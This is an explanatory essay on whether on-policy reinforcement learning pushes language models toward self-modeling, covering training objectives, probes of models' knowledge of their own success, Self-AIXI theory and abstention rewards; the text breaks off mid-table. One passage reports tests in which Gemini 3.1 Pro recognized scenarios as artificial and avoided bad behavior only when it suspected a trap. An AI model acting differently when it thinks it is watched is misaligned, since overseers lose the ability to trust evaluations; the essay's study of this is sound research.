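# Why on-policy reinforcement learning might create pressure for self-modeling

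## Imitation, on-policy reinforcement learning and what counts as a self-model

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Developers set the network's parameters in several rounds of training. In the first and longest, the model learns to predict text that people wrote. Later rounds increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a score on each answer determines how the parameters change. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next output in each context. Training is on-policy when the outputs come from the current version of the model, and off-policy when they come from people,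 other models or earlier versions.

Some researchers suspect that moving from imitation to on-policy training changes what information is useful to a model. To imitate other people's text, a model needs information about those people. A model trained on the results of its own answers might also benefit from information about itself, such as what it is about to write or how likely it is to get a problem right. Researchers disagree about whether training favors such self-modeling, and much of the disagreement is about the mechanics of training.

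### Training on text from elsewhere

In pretraining, the model works through a document and at each position gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, π_θ for the model, y_t for the token at position t and y_{<t} for everything before it. A probability of 0.5 on the right token gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The document stays the same whatever the model predicts. If the model puts nearly all its probability on "Paris" where the author wrote "Lyon", the loss is high, but the next prediction still starts from "Lyon". G. and Lindsey (2026) infer in *From Simulation to Enaction* that pretraining offers no incentive to model the consequences of one's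 own outputs, since those outputs never affect what comes next.

Supervised finetuning (SFT) uses the same loss on different text. Developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to reproduce each response token by token, leaving the prompt's tokens out of the loss. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a shift from human-written examples to model-generated ones. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people, while Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by other models. In both cases, SFT does not score any text that the model being trained writes.

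Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs. For each prompt x the dataset holds a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, Δ(y) is how far training has moved the log-probability of response y away from the copy's, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Before the first update both shifts are zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Only the gap matters: Lambert notes that both probabilities often drop during training, the rejected one faster.

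The pairs are usually stored in a fixed dataset, and their sources vary. For Olmo 3, another open model, the preferred responses came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small Qwen model. Tülu 3's pairs also included responses from the model being trained. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, the DPO pairs come from the model produced by SFT. The method still counts as off-policy because the model's parameters change during DPO while the responses stay the same. Online variants of DPO generate new responses during training.

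### Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no example responses. The model receives a prompt and writes a complete attempt, called a rollout or an episode. A program then compares the final answer with a known one, or runs tests on the code. Usually the whole attempt gets a single score, called an outcome reward, which is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers, but the model still writes the text being scored.

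The quantity to raise is the average reward over the model's own outputs. A change in the parameters alters which outputs turn up, and the checking program offers no slope to follow. The policy gradient gets around both difficulties:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

J is the average reward, and the expectation is over outputs y sampled from the model itself. The term ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make the sampled output more probable. The factor A is the advantage, which measures how much better this rollout scored than the model's average on the prompt. The update makes the output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Using the raw reward instead of A would give the same expected gradient, but subtracting an average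 makes the estimate less noisy.

*DeepSeekMath* writes SFT in the same form. In SFT, the output y comes from a dataset and every example has weight 1. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates y, and the weight depends on the reward y receives.

The average has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a separate value network to predict the eventual reward from each point in an answer. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. In its simplest form, the advantage of answer i in a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G is

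$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose the model writes four answers to an algebra problem and the first and third are correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and subtracting their mean of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The update makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistake in a correct answer gets the same advantage as the step that fixed it. The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, so the advantages become +1 and −1. A later variant drops the division.

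If only one of the four had been correct, its advantage would have been +0.75 and the others would have had −0.25 each. When all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. The group mean in effect measures the model's success rate on a prompt, but the training program computes it outside the model. The model never receives it as input, and GRPO does not train any part of the network to predict it.

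In practice, training is on-policy to varying degrees. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and made a single update before sampling again. Other developers make several updates on each batch, or keep sampling while the parameters change, and then correct for the mismatch. Fresh samples seem to help. *DeepSeekMath* compared finetuning a model on its own correct answers sampled once at the start with finetuning it on correct answers sampled from the current model. The two methods did about equally well early on, but later the one with fresh samples did clearly better.

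A finished model has usually been through most of these stages. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then a short run of RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that made RLVR popular, went through SFT on filtered samples from an earlier reinforcement-learning run, then large-scale RLVR, then SFT on some 800,000 examples built largely from the resulting model's outputs, then more reinforcement learning. If such a model turns out to have some grasp of its own abilities, any of the stages could be responsible, and even the SFT data may reflect earlier on-policy training.

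### Three things called a self-model

As a working definition, a self-model is information inside a model about its own behavior or abilities that affects what the model does. Researchers look for self-models in at least three places, and a positive result in one is only weak evidence about the others.

One is an implicit value estimate, an internal signal that tracks how likely the model is to succeed from its current position. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) looked for one in models solving competition mathematics. They sampled up to 50 answers per problem and recorded the fraction correct. They then trained a probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict this success rate from the model's internal activations just before the answer begins. For two Qwen models specialized in mathematics, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64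 with the actual success rates, compared with 0.47 for a baseline that used only the words of the problem.

Such a probe partly detects how hard a problem is in general. The problems in this experiment had difficulty ratings based on human students' results, and Lugoloobi and colleagues could recover those ratings from the activations more accurately than they could recover the model's own success rate. But in a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the probe for the model's own success predicted the model's failures better than the student ratings did. That comparison is the reason to think the signal reflects the model as well as the problem.

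Other probing results lack such a comparison or are less favorable to probes. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that, before the model has written anything, a probe correctly ranks a program that will pass its tests above one that will fail 88 percent of the time. Ranking by prompt length alone is correct 66 percent of the time. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that four simple measures of a problem's difficulty outperformed every probe at that same point when all were tested on material unlike their training data.

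A probe also shows only that information is present. G. and Lindsey could read a model's output entropy (how spread out its next-token probabilities are) from its activations, but raising or lowering those activations barely changed the entropy. By the definition above, a signal that affects nothing would not yet be a self-model.

Another way to look for a self-model is to test whether a model's behavior varies with its own reliability. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed the idea from tests in which animals can decline a trial when they are unsure. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model is not asked how confident it is. It either answers each question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. Ackerman checked whether models kept the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test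 and delegated the rest, after controlling for question length, topic and other outward signs of difficulty. Many did so to a statistically significant extent, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four question sets, the correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

The remaining sense, reportable self-knowledge, is accurate information about itself that a model can state when asked. Testing it requires care because models resemble each other. If nearly all of them agree with a statement eight times in ten, a model that predicts this rate for itself may know only how language models generally behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) therefore tests whether models can predict how they differ from other models. One question asks a model how many more or fewer times it would answer yes to a family of items than a typical language model would. The correct answer is the model's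 measured deviation from the others, which, unlike the raw rate, hardly correlates between models. The paper concludes that deployed models lack this knowledge but leaves open whether finetuning could supply it.

A model could have any of these without the others. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites work in which a model internally ranked the correct answer to a factual question highest but systematically failed to give it. An internal estimate of success could likewise fail to show up in a model's output. A model that passed every long question to its teammate would look sensibly cautious if long questions happened to be hard, even if it had no internal estimate of its own chances. A model finetuned to recite its measured habits might do so accurately without this affecting its other choices.

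None of the three implies anything like awareness. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes self-modeling, such as predicting one's own outputs, from introspection, which would involve explicit awareness of one's own processing. It interprets the self-prediction experiments as showing that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but not as demonstrating introspection.

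### What pressure means

Training creates pressure toward a self-model when a model with information about itself gets a lower loss than a model that solves problems equally well and differs only in lacking that information. In reinforcement learning, the loss is the negative of the average reward.

Whether reinforcement learning creates pressure for self-modeling can depend on how answers are scored. In a hypothetical case, a model gets half its questions right 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, and it may decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0, a model that always answers averages 0. A model that recognizes the questions it tends to fail and declines them averages 0.4, so there is pressure to tell the two halves apart. If wrong answers lose no points, always answering averages 0.5 and declining the hard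 half averages 0.45. Recognizing the hard questions then no longer improves the score, at least when declining is all the model can do with that information.

Pressure can also be more or less direct. When *Strangers to Themselves* finetunes models on the measured gap between their own answer rates and those of other models, the training target itself describes what sets the model apart, so the loss cannot fall far without something like self-knowledge. A reward for correct algebra creates pressure for self-knowledge only if self-knowledge helps the model get the algebra right. Even strong pressure may have no effect if training never happens to produce the relevant change in the model. A model may also develop a self-model without any such pressure, for instance as a by-product of learning to predict text in general.

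Researchers disagree about whether training a language model on its own outputs adds to any pressure from imitation toward internal estimates of success, behavior that tracks reliability, or accurate self-report. G. and Lindsey hold that a model producing its own responses can benefit from recognizing that it is doing so, while *Strangers to Themselves* asserts that nothing in training selects for accurate self-models. The theoretical questions are whether acting on one's own outputs rewards predicting them, and whether right-or-wrong rewards could teach a model much about itself when they carry at most one bit per sampled answer, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). The experimental questions are whether models with such training recognize their own text, predict their own behavior and judge their own chances of success better than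 models without it, and whether the on-policy stage caused any difference.

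## The case that acting on one's own outputs rewards predicting them

In imitation learning, the target is the same whichever model is being trained, but when a model has to finish a task itself, its best next step depends on what it will do afterwards and how well. The argument that on-policy training favors self-modeling starts from this difference, which follows from the definitions of the two objectives.

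### How the value of a step depends on the model

Suppose that after some text h a human writer picks the next token a with probability p(a | h), and a model predicts it with probability q(a | h). The model's average loss is

$$-\sum_a p(a \mid h)\,\log q(a \mid h) \;=\; H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

H(p) is the entropy of the writer's choice, which no predictor can change. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best prediction is therefore p, which describes only the writer. This target is the same for every network, although a network that is poor at arithmetic may miss it by more than one that is good at arithmetic.

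Reinforcement learning judges a step by its value, the reward that a policy can expect from that point on. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, write value as a pair of linked equations. Up to a constant factor,

$$V^\pi(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, Q^\pi(h,a), \qquad Q^\pi(h,a) = \sum_e \nu(e \mid h,a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(hae)\,\big]$$

V^π(h) is the value of history h when actions are chosen by policy π. Q^π(h,a) is the value of taking action a after h and following π from then on. The environment ν responds to the action with an observation and a reward r, together written e, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action therefore depends on the value of the next history, which depends on π's probabilities for the next action, and so on for every later action.

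When the only response is a score on the finished answer, the second equation reduces to

$$Q^\pi(h,a) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid h,a)\, R(h,a,y)$$

where y is the rest of the answer and R is 1 if the finished answer passes and 0 if it fails. This is the probability that the model ends up right if it writes a and then carries on as it usually does. Two models with the same half-finished answer and the same grader can have different best next tokens, because they would carry on differently.

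The rewards in RLVR are noisy samples of Q^π(h,a). In GRPO, the advantage averaged over rollouts in which the model wrote a after h is roughly Q^π(h,a) minus the model's average score on the prompt. The training signal for each token therefore depends on how the model tends to continue. A model that could estimate Q^π before choosing a token would choose better than an otherwise equal model that could not.

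If an agent were certain to act perfectly from the next step onward, its best current step would depend only on the task, not on its own later behavior. But a network that fails a certain kind of step more than half the time is not certain to act perfectly.

### A choice between two routes

Suppose a model can solve one kind of problem in two ways. Route A has one hard step, which the model gets right 40 percent of the time. Route B has ten routine steps, and the model gets each of them right 97 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the model completes route B without a mistake about 74 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰). Human authors, who usually manage the hard step, take route A in 80 percent of the texts the model learned from.

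A perfect imitator also takes A 80 percent of the time, so its success rate is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.74, or about 47 percent. Imitation training would not change this, because the average loss on the choice of route is lowest at the human proportions. It is 0.50 there and would rise to about 3.7 if the model put 99 percent of its probability on B.

Reinforcement learning starts from the same 47 percent success rate. Rollouts on route B average 0.27 above the model's mean score and rollouts on route A average 0.07 below it, so the updates move probability toward B. Once the model takes B nearly every time, it succeeds about 74 percent of the time.

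Which route is better depends on the model's abilities and tendencies. If it got the routine steps right only 90 percent of the time, route B would succeed 35 percent of the time and A would be the better choice. The routes are equally likely to succeed at just over 91 percent per step. The better route can also change during training. Practice on A might raise the model's success rate on the hard step above 74 percent, and then the model should switch back to A. A model prone to skipping steps halfway through B will succeed on B less often than its skill at each step suggests.

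The model could still learn to take route B out of habit, without representing anything about itself. Self-knowledge helps further when the better route varies between problems. Suppose half the problems involve longer numbers, on which the model gets each routine step right only 90 percent of the time. The imitator then averages about 43 percent, and a model that always takes B averages 54. A model that recognizes where its routine steps are unreliable, and takes A there, averages 57. With these figures, the habit adds about 11 points over imitation, and knowledge of one's own reliability adds another 3. The example does produce pressure toward self-knowledge, but most of the improvement comes without it, though other figures would change the proportions.

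### Closing the loop between output and input

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) reaches a related conclusion from active inference, a theory from neuroscience and cognitive science. In this theory, living things reduce the gap between the sensory input they predict and the input they get, partly by revising their predictions and partly by acting on the world to change the input. Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models fit this description, except that the effects of their outputs seldom came back to them. A model's outputs do affect the world, for example when people publish them or carry out a plan the model wrote. But developers at the time trained a new generation only about once a year, mostly without data on what the last one had caused.

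They expected the loop to close as models' outputs spread on the web and entered later training sets, as developers finetuned on conversations with users, and eventually through continuous training on outputs and replies. They call a loop tighter when the delay is shorter, when successive versions share more of their weights, and when interactions make up more of the training data. They predict that tighter loops will make models more self-aware, meaning that models will acquire more information about themselves and the effects of their actions. They compare a model to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and wants to find themselves in the pictures. Knowing their own hair color would help. Another highly effective way would be to wave a hand and look for the picture that shows the movement.

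By these measures, on-policy reinforcement learning is a tight loop. The weights hardly change between a rollout and the next update, and all the text in the update is the model's own. Yet Kulveit and colleagues count reinforcement learning from human feedback as only a minimal version, because nothing that happens after deployment feeds back into training. The camera analogy also requires a visible response. When a model solves a mathematics problem under RLVR, the only response is a score, which alters the parameters but never appears in the model's input. A model that runs a program and reads the error message is closer to the person waving a hand. Kulveit and colleagues support the prediction with theory and this analogy, not an experiment.

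*Conditioning Predictive Models* (evhub, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) claims that situational awareness, a model's understanding of how it fits into the world, adds very little to the model's performance at predicting text, but that this can change once developers introduce reinforcement learning. In a forum discussion, a reader, Jacob Pfau, questioned the claim because he expected the benefit to grow as developers clean their datasets more strictly. The first author, Evan Hubinger, replied that situational awareness does matter in pretraining, but less than in "basically any RL setup", where the model acts directly in the world.

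Hubinger also pointed to a footnote listing ways in which situational awareness could help a model that only predicts text. Such a model might do better by understanding how developers select the data, by using its own structure to predict other AI systems, or by predicting its own output where that output has entered the training set. In the last case, the target of imitation does depend on the predictor, which is not unusual now that developers finetune on so much model-written text. Hubinger thus claims that pretraining and reinforcement learning differ in degree, but doesn't estimate by how much.

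*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 forum post, argues that self-modeling comes from dealing with others. In its opening example, a chess player leaves a piece unprotected and sees that the opponent has not noticed. The player makes the next move quickly and casually, since a long pause might reveal the mistake. This requires modeling what the opponent thinks the player is thinking. The post argues that post-training puts language models in a similar position, because they have to satisfy users who have expectations about them. As evidence, it describes tests in which Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized that a scenario was artificial. When the model took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation, it might treat bad behavior as expected, but when it took the scenario for a trap, it avoided the behavior. The tests show the model responding to what it infers about the experimenters, but they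 are weaker evidence that it predicts itself.

The post then defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action if believing it reliably leads to the grabbing. A predictor whose predictions bring about its actions has to anticipate those actions to be accurate. The definition fits a language model almost literally, because each token is sampled from the model's own predicted probabilities. Predicting its own next token is trivial, though, and even a pure imitator does it, so the claim is substantial only for behavior many tokens ahead. The post acknowledges that it lacks a full mathematical model of such an agent. It also attributes self-modeling to post-training in general, so it gives no reason to expect more of it from on-policy reinforcement learning than from SFT or DPO.

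### Treating one's own words as actions

Kulveit and colleagues also note that a language model's output returns to its input in the same form as everyone else's text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) had already explained why this causes problems for an imitator that has to act.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The opened box always contains the prize in these recordings, so when the expert opens box 1, the model is right to predict a prize with certainty. But when the model has to choose, it can only pick a box at random. If it then treats its own pick like the expert's, it predicts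 the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The error lies in a single factor of the calculation. Write θ for the hidden arrangement, a for the choice and o for what the box turns out to contain. The two ways to update beliefs about θ are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

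The notation do(a), from causal inference, marks a as something the agent itself brought about. The factor P(a | θ) treats the choice of a as evidence about the hidden fact θ. It belongs in the calculation when someone who knew θ made the choice. If the model chose a without knowing θ, the calculation should omit this factor and use only the outcome as evidence.

The mistake can persist even when the imitator sees the outcomes of its actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert to be imitated pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. In three runs of twenty pulls each, an imitator that counted its own pulls as evidence settled on the best arm once and kept mostly to worse arms twice. When the imitator instead treated its pulls as interventions, it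 came to favor the best arm in all three runs.

To see where the difference comes from, suppose the imitator first tries arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower the probability that arm 3 is the best from 20 percent to about 8 percent. But an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 when it is the best arm as when it isn't, so an imitator that treats its own pull as an expert's raises the probability to 33 percent instead.

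For a language model, θ can be anything the writers of its training text knew and the model does not. If a textbook states that a number must be even, that is good evidence, because the author had probably checked. If the model writes the same sentence as a guess, it is no evidence. A model that cannot tell these cases apart will build on its guesses as if an expert had written them. Ortega and colleagues add that the distinction matters most when the input is ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more, and matters little when the rest of the input already reveals θ.

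The proposed remedy uses on-policy data. The agent predicts what the expert would do, samples its own action from that prediction and observes the result. An expert who knows θ then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the loss compares the agent's prediction with the expert's choice. Since the agent's own samples carry no information about θ, an agent that treats them as evidence about θ gets a higher loss. Recordings of an expert are generally not enough, because once the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies.

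This remedy corrects the agent through practice on histories that contain its own actions, without using reward. Reinforcement learning might have the same effect, and Ortega and colleagues observe that its standard formulation already treats actions as choices rather than evidence. But a language model starts reinforcement learning after being trained to imitate human text, and their analysis does not establish how quickly right-or-wrong scores would correct what it learned from that text.

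The self-knowledge involved is also limited, because the model has to distinguish the tokens it wrote from those others wrote, which does not require predicting what it will write next. Chat formats supply much of this information by labeling each turn with its author. A model has to recognize its own text unaided only where the labels are missing or wrong, as with a prefill. Whether models can do this is an empirical question.

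### An ideal agent that predicts itself

An agent can learn about itself from its own actions, even if it learns nothing about the world from them. Catt and colleagues based an idealized agent, Self-AIXI, on this principle. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal agent. AIXI starts with a prior probability for every environment in a very large class, typically all those that a computer could simulate, and updates these probabilities as it observes. It then searches through every possible future and takes the action with the highest value, assuming it will also act optimally afterwards. No computer could run AIXI. AIXI doesn't need to predict its own actions, because the search that gives its present action also gives its future ones.

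Self-AIXI replaces the search with a prediction. It has two mixtures, one over possible environments and one over possible policies:

$$\xi(e \mid h,a) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid h,a), \qquad \zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

The first, ξ, predicts what the environment will do, with weights w that reflect how well each candidate environment has predicted past observations. The second, ζ, predicts what the agent itself will do. After each action a the agent updates the weights of the candidate policies by Bayes' rule:

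$$\omega(\pi \mid ha) = \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)}$$

Suppose there were only two candidates with equal weights, one that takes route B 90 percent of the time and one that takes it 20 percent of the time. The agent would first predict that it will take B with 55 percent probability. After taking B once, it would raise the first candidate's weight to 82 percent and predict B again with 77 percent probability.

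To choose an action, Self-AIXI maximizes value on the assumption that it will go on as ζ predicts:

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a \, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

This is the value from the two-route example, with predictions in place of the true environment and the true policy. The agent optimizes only its current action. The best available action is at least as good as the average of the actions ζ predicts, so each choice matches or improves on the behavior the agent expected of itself. That choice then enters the history, and ζ learns to predict it. Catt and colleagues compare this with game-playing programs such as MuZero, which train a network to predict the moves that their own search selects. They also tested rough, computable versions of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five small environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

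Their main theorem is that Self-AIXI's expected value approaches AIXI's as the interaction continues indefinitely. It assumes that the true environment is among the candidates for ξ, and that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the candidates for ζ, which researchers call a grain of truth. It also assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", meaning that, on average, its shortfall from optimal play after the worst available action is not much larger than its shortfall after the action it actually takes. The proof needs a condition like this because the agent gathers evidence only along the paths it follows, and the optimal path may be a different one. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds in all but some exotic cases, but did not prove it. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025), which connects Self-AIXI with active inference, summarizes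 the result as if sufficiently broad candidate classes were enough.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found gaps in the proof. The original paper had not constructed any class of policies that contains Self-AIXI. Such a class is hard to find because the agent's behavior depends on predictions based on the whole class, and a program given a perfect prediction of its own behavior could do the opposite. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. It avoids contradiction by sometimes answering at random. The team proved that the policies computable with such an oracle include a suitable mixture ζ and a version of Self-AIXI that uses it. A computer could approximate some of these oracles ever more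 closely, but it couldn't calculate how close it had come.

Wyeth and colleagues also corrected one of the original equations, which did not count the action an agent is considering as evidence about which policy it is following. An agent that considers starting on route B should expect itself to continue as a policy that starts on B would. They did not change the off-policy condition, and said that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

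Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed that condition by adding random exploration. They call the original assumptions unjustified and credit Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, with the observation. Their agent takes its preferred action most of the time, but with a small probability τ it picks uniformly at random among the available actions. Every finite detour then has some chance of happening. With two actions and τ at 0.1, the agent makes any given three-step detour at least once in 8,000 tries on average. Its predictions therefore have to become accurate for paths it does not prefer as well as for those it does. Because the agent never stops making random moves, it only gets close to optimal, and how close depends on τ. The proof still needs the grain of truth, for which Kim and Lee also use reflective oracles.

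These theorems show that a certain kind of self-prediction, together with one step of optimization at a time, is enough for near-optimal behavior in the long run, but not that it is necessary. AIXI reaches the optimum without predicting its own actions. The main subject of Kim and Lee's paper is another agent, AIQI, which models neither the environment nor its own actions. It predicts only the total reward it will collect after each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. With the same kind of exploration and its own version of the grain of truth, it too becomes nearly optimal. AIQI still has a self-model of a sort, since the rewards it predicts depend on its own future behavior. In a language model, the counterpart would be an implicit value estimate.

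All these agents also predict themselves by design. Catt and colleagues defined Self-AIXI to include the self-predictor ζ, with perfect Bayesian updating and unlimited time. A language model starts without a self-predictor, and a proof that an agent does well with one does not imply that gradient updates would build one.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take self-prediction further by dropping the separation between ζ and ξ. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes that contain the agent, and predict their own actions and incoming observations with one joint model. The motive is again the presence of other agents, since an agent has to model itself to predict others that are predicting it. With a joint model, an agent's own action can be evidence about the world. If two copies of a program each have to choose whether to cooperate,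 either copy's choice is a good indication of the other's. This is consistent with the two-box example, because a blind guess has no connection with where the prize is, whereas the same program produces both copies' choices.

Meulemans and colleagues regard their agents as an appealing theoretical model of systems built on language models, which also use a single network to predict actions and observations. But they say that developers currently tend to use the pretrained predictor only as a starting point for the policy, then apply reinforcement learning that improves the policy on past data. By their account, this training does not learn from the network's predictions of a changing future, including the agent's own behavior.

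## The case that rewards on a model's own answers teach it what it knows

A model that has to act may gain from predicting what it will do, and also from predicting which questions it can answer. Imitation can make that second prediction worse, because the people who write training text can answer different questions from the model. A model that copies their confidence will sound sure about some questions it gets wrong and unsure about others it could get right. A score on the model's own answers depends on what the model can answer, so some researchers expect training on such scores to correct this mismatch.

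### Copying the confidence of someone who knows more

Suppose a model has to continue a biography after the words "was born on", and the date appeared nowhere in its earlier training data. The author had looked it up. The model can only average over the dates the author might have found:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

Here x is the text so far, y is the continuation, and h is the fact that the author had and the model lacks. The best prediction gives each day of the year a probability of roughly 1 in 365, which accurately represents the model's ignorance. But to write text, a program has to draw one date, and the sentence then states that date as firmly as the author would have. The opposite error occurs when an author was unsure of something the model has read many times, because a model that imitates the author well reproduces that doubt.

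According to The Decoder, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described supervised finetuning in a 2023 talk as teaching a model how to use facts it already has. If the model learned in pretraining that Star Wars is science fiction, an example that asks for the genre teaches it to answer correctly. If it never came across the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, an example with the right answer, "Solo", teaches it to answer without knowing. The people who write the examples usually cannot tell whether the model knows the answer. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model imitates the answers of a larger one that knows more.

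Schulman proposed using imitation to teach a model how to express uncertainty, question a premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. The proposal relies on the observation that language models already seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. If so, reward would just have to connect this estimate to what the model writes, and the estimate would count as a self-model only once it was connected.

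Yoav Goldberg (2023) gave a more detailed version of the argument, limited to questions that a model must answer from memory. When a training example contains a fact the model lacks, the model may memorize that one answer, which does little harm but does not help with other questions. It may instead generalize and learn to make up answers of the right form. In reinforcement learning, made-up answers are usually wrong and score badly, so Goldberg expected the model to learn to rely on what it knows or abstain.

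Goldberg also saw two difficulties. If a model never writes "I don't know", rewards can't reinforce that answer, and the model may first have to learn it by imitation. The rewards must also be set carefully, perhaps high for a correct answer, fairly low for abstaining and strongly negative for an error, or the model may abstain too often.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B on two versions of a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The versions differed only in the labels on unfamiliar questions, those where the pretrained model gave the right answer little probability. In the first version, these labels were spread evenly across all four letters. In the second, they were always one of the same two letters. Both finetuned models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less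 familiar, the first model moved toward equal probabilities for all four letters and the second toward an even split between its two. On questions it cannot answer, a finetuned model apparently falls back on whatever response gave the lowest average loss on the finetuning questions it could not answer, which with ordinary labels is a plausible guess.

The same result suggests how imitation could teach a model to abstain. Kang and colleagues relabeled the unfamiliar questions in a trivia dataset with "I don't know", and after supervised finetuning the model gave this response more often as questions became less familiar. But someone has to test the model first to find out which questions to relabel, so the labels contain information about that particular model that ordinary demonstrations lack.

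Kang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two models on their own answers, with abstaining added as a fifth option. Both models earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, and only the score for abstaining differed. The model that also lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, while the model with no penalty for abstaining increasingly abstained.

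### When declining to answer pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With L = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. With L = 3, the threshold rises to 75 percent, and with L = 0, the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right.

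More generally, if the scores for a correct answer, an abstention and an error are c, a and w, the threshold is (a − w)/(c − w). The threshold depends only on the spacing of the scores, not on whether an error has a negative score. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the threshold was 60 percent when abstaining carried no penalty and zero when it carried the same penalty as an error. A random guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so a model with no idea of the answer should abstain under the first reward and guess under the second, which is roughly what the trained models did.

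A threshold creates pressure for self-knowledge only if some questions fall on each side of it. For the earlier model, which gets an easy half of its questions right 90 percent of the time and a hard half 10 percent, higher penalties change the average scores as follows:

| Penalty L | Threshold | Answer everything | Decline everything | Answer only the easy half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
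| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
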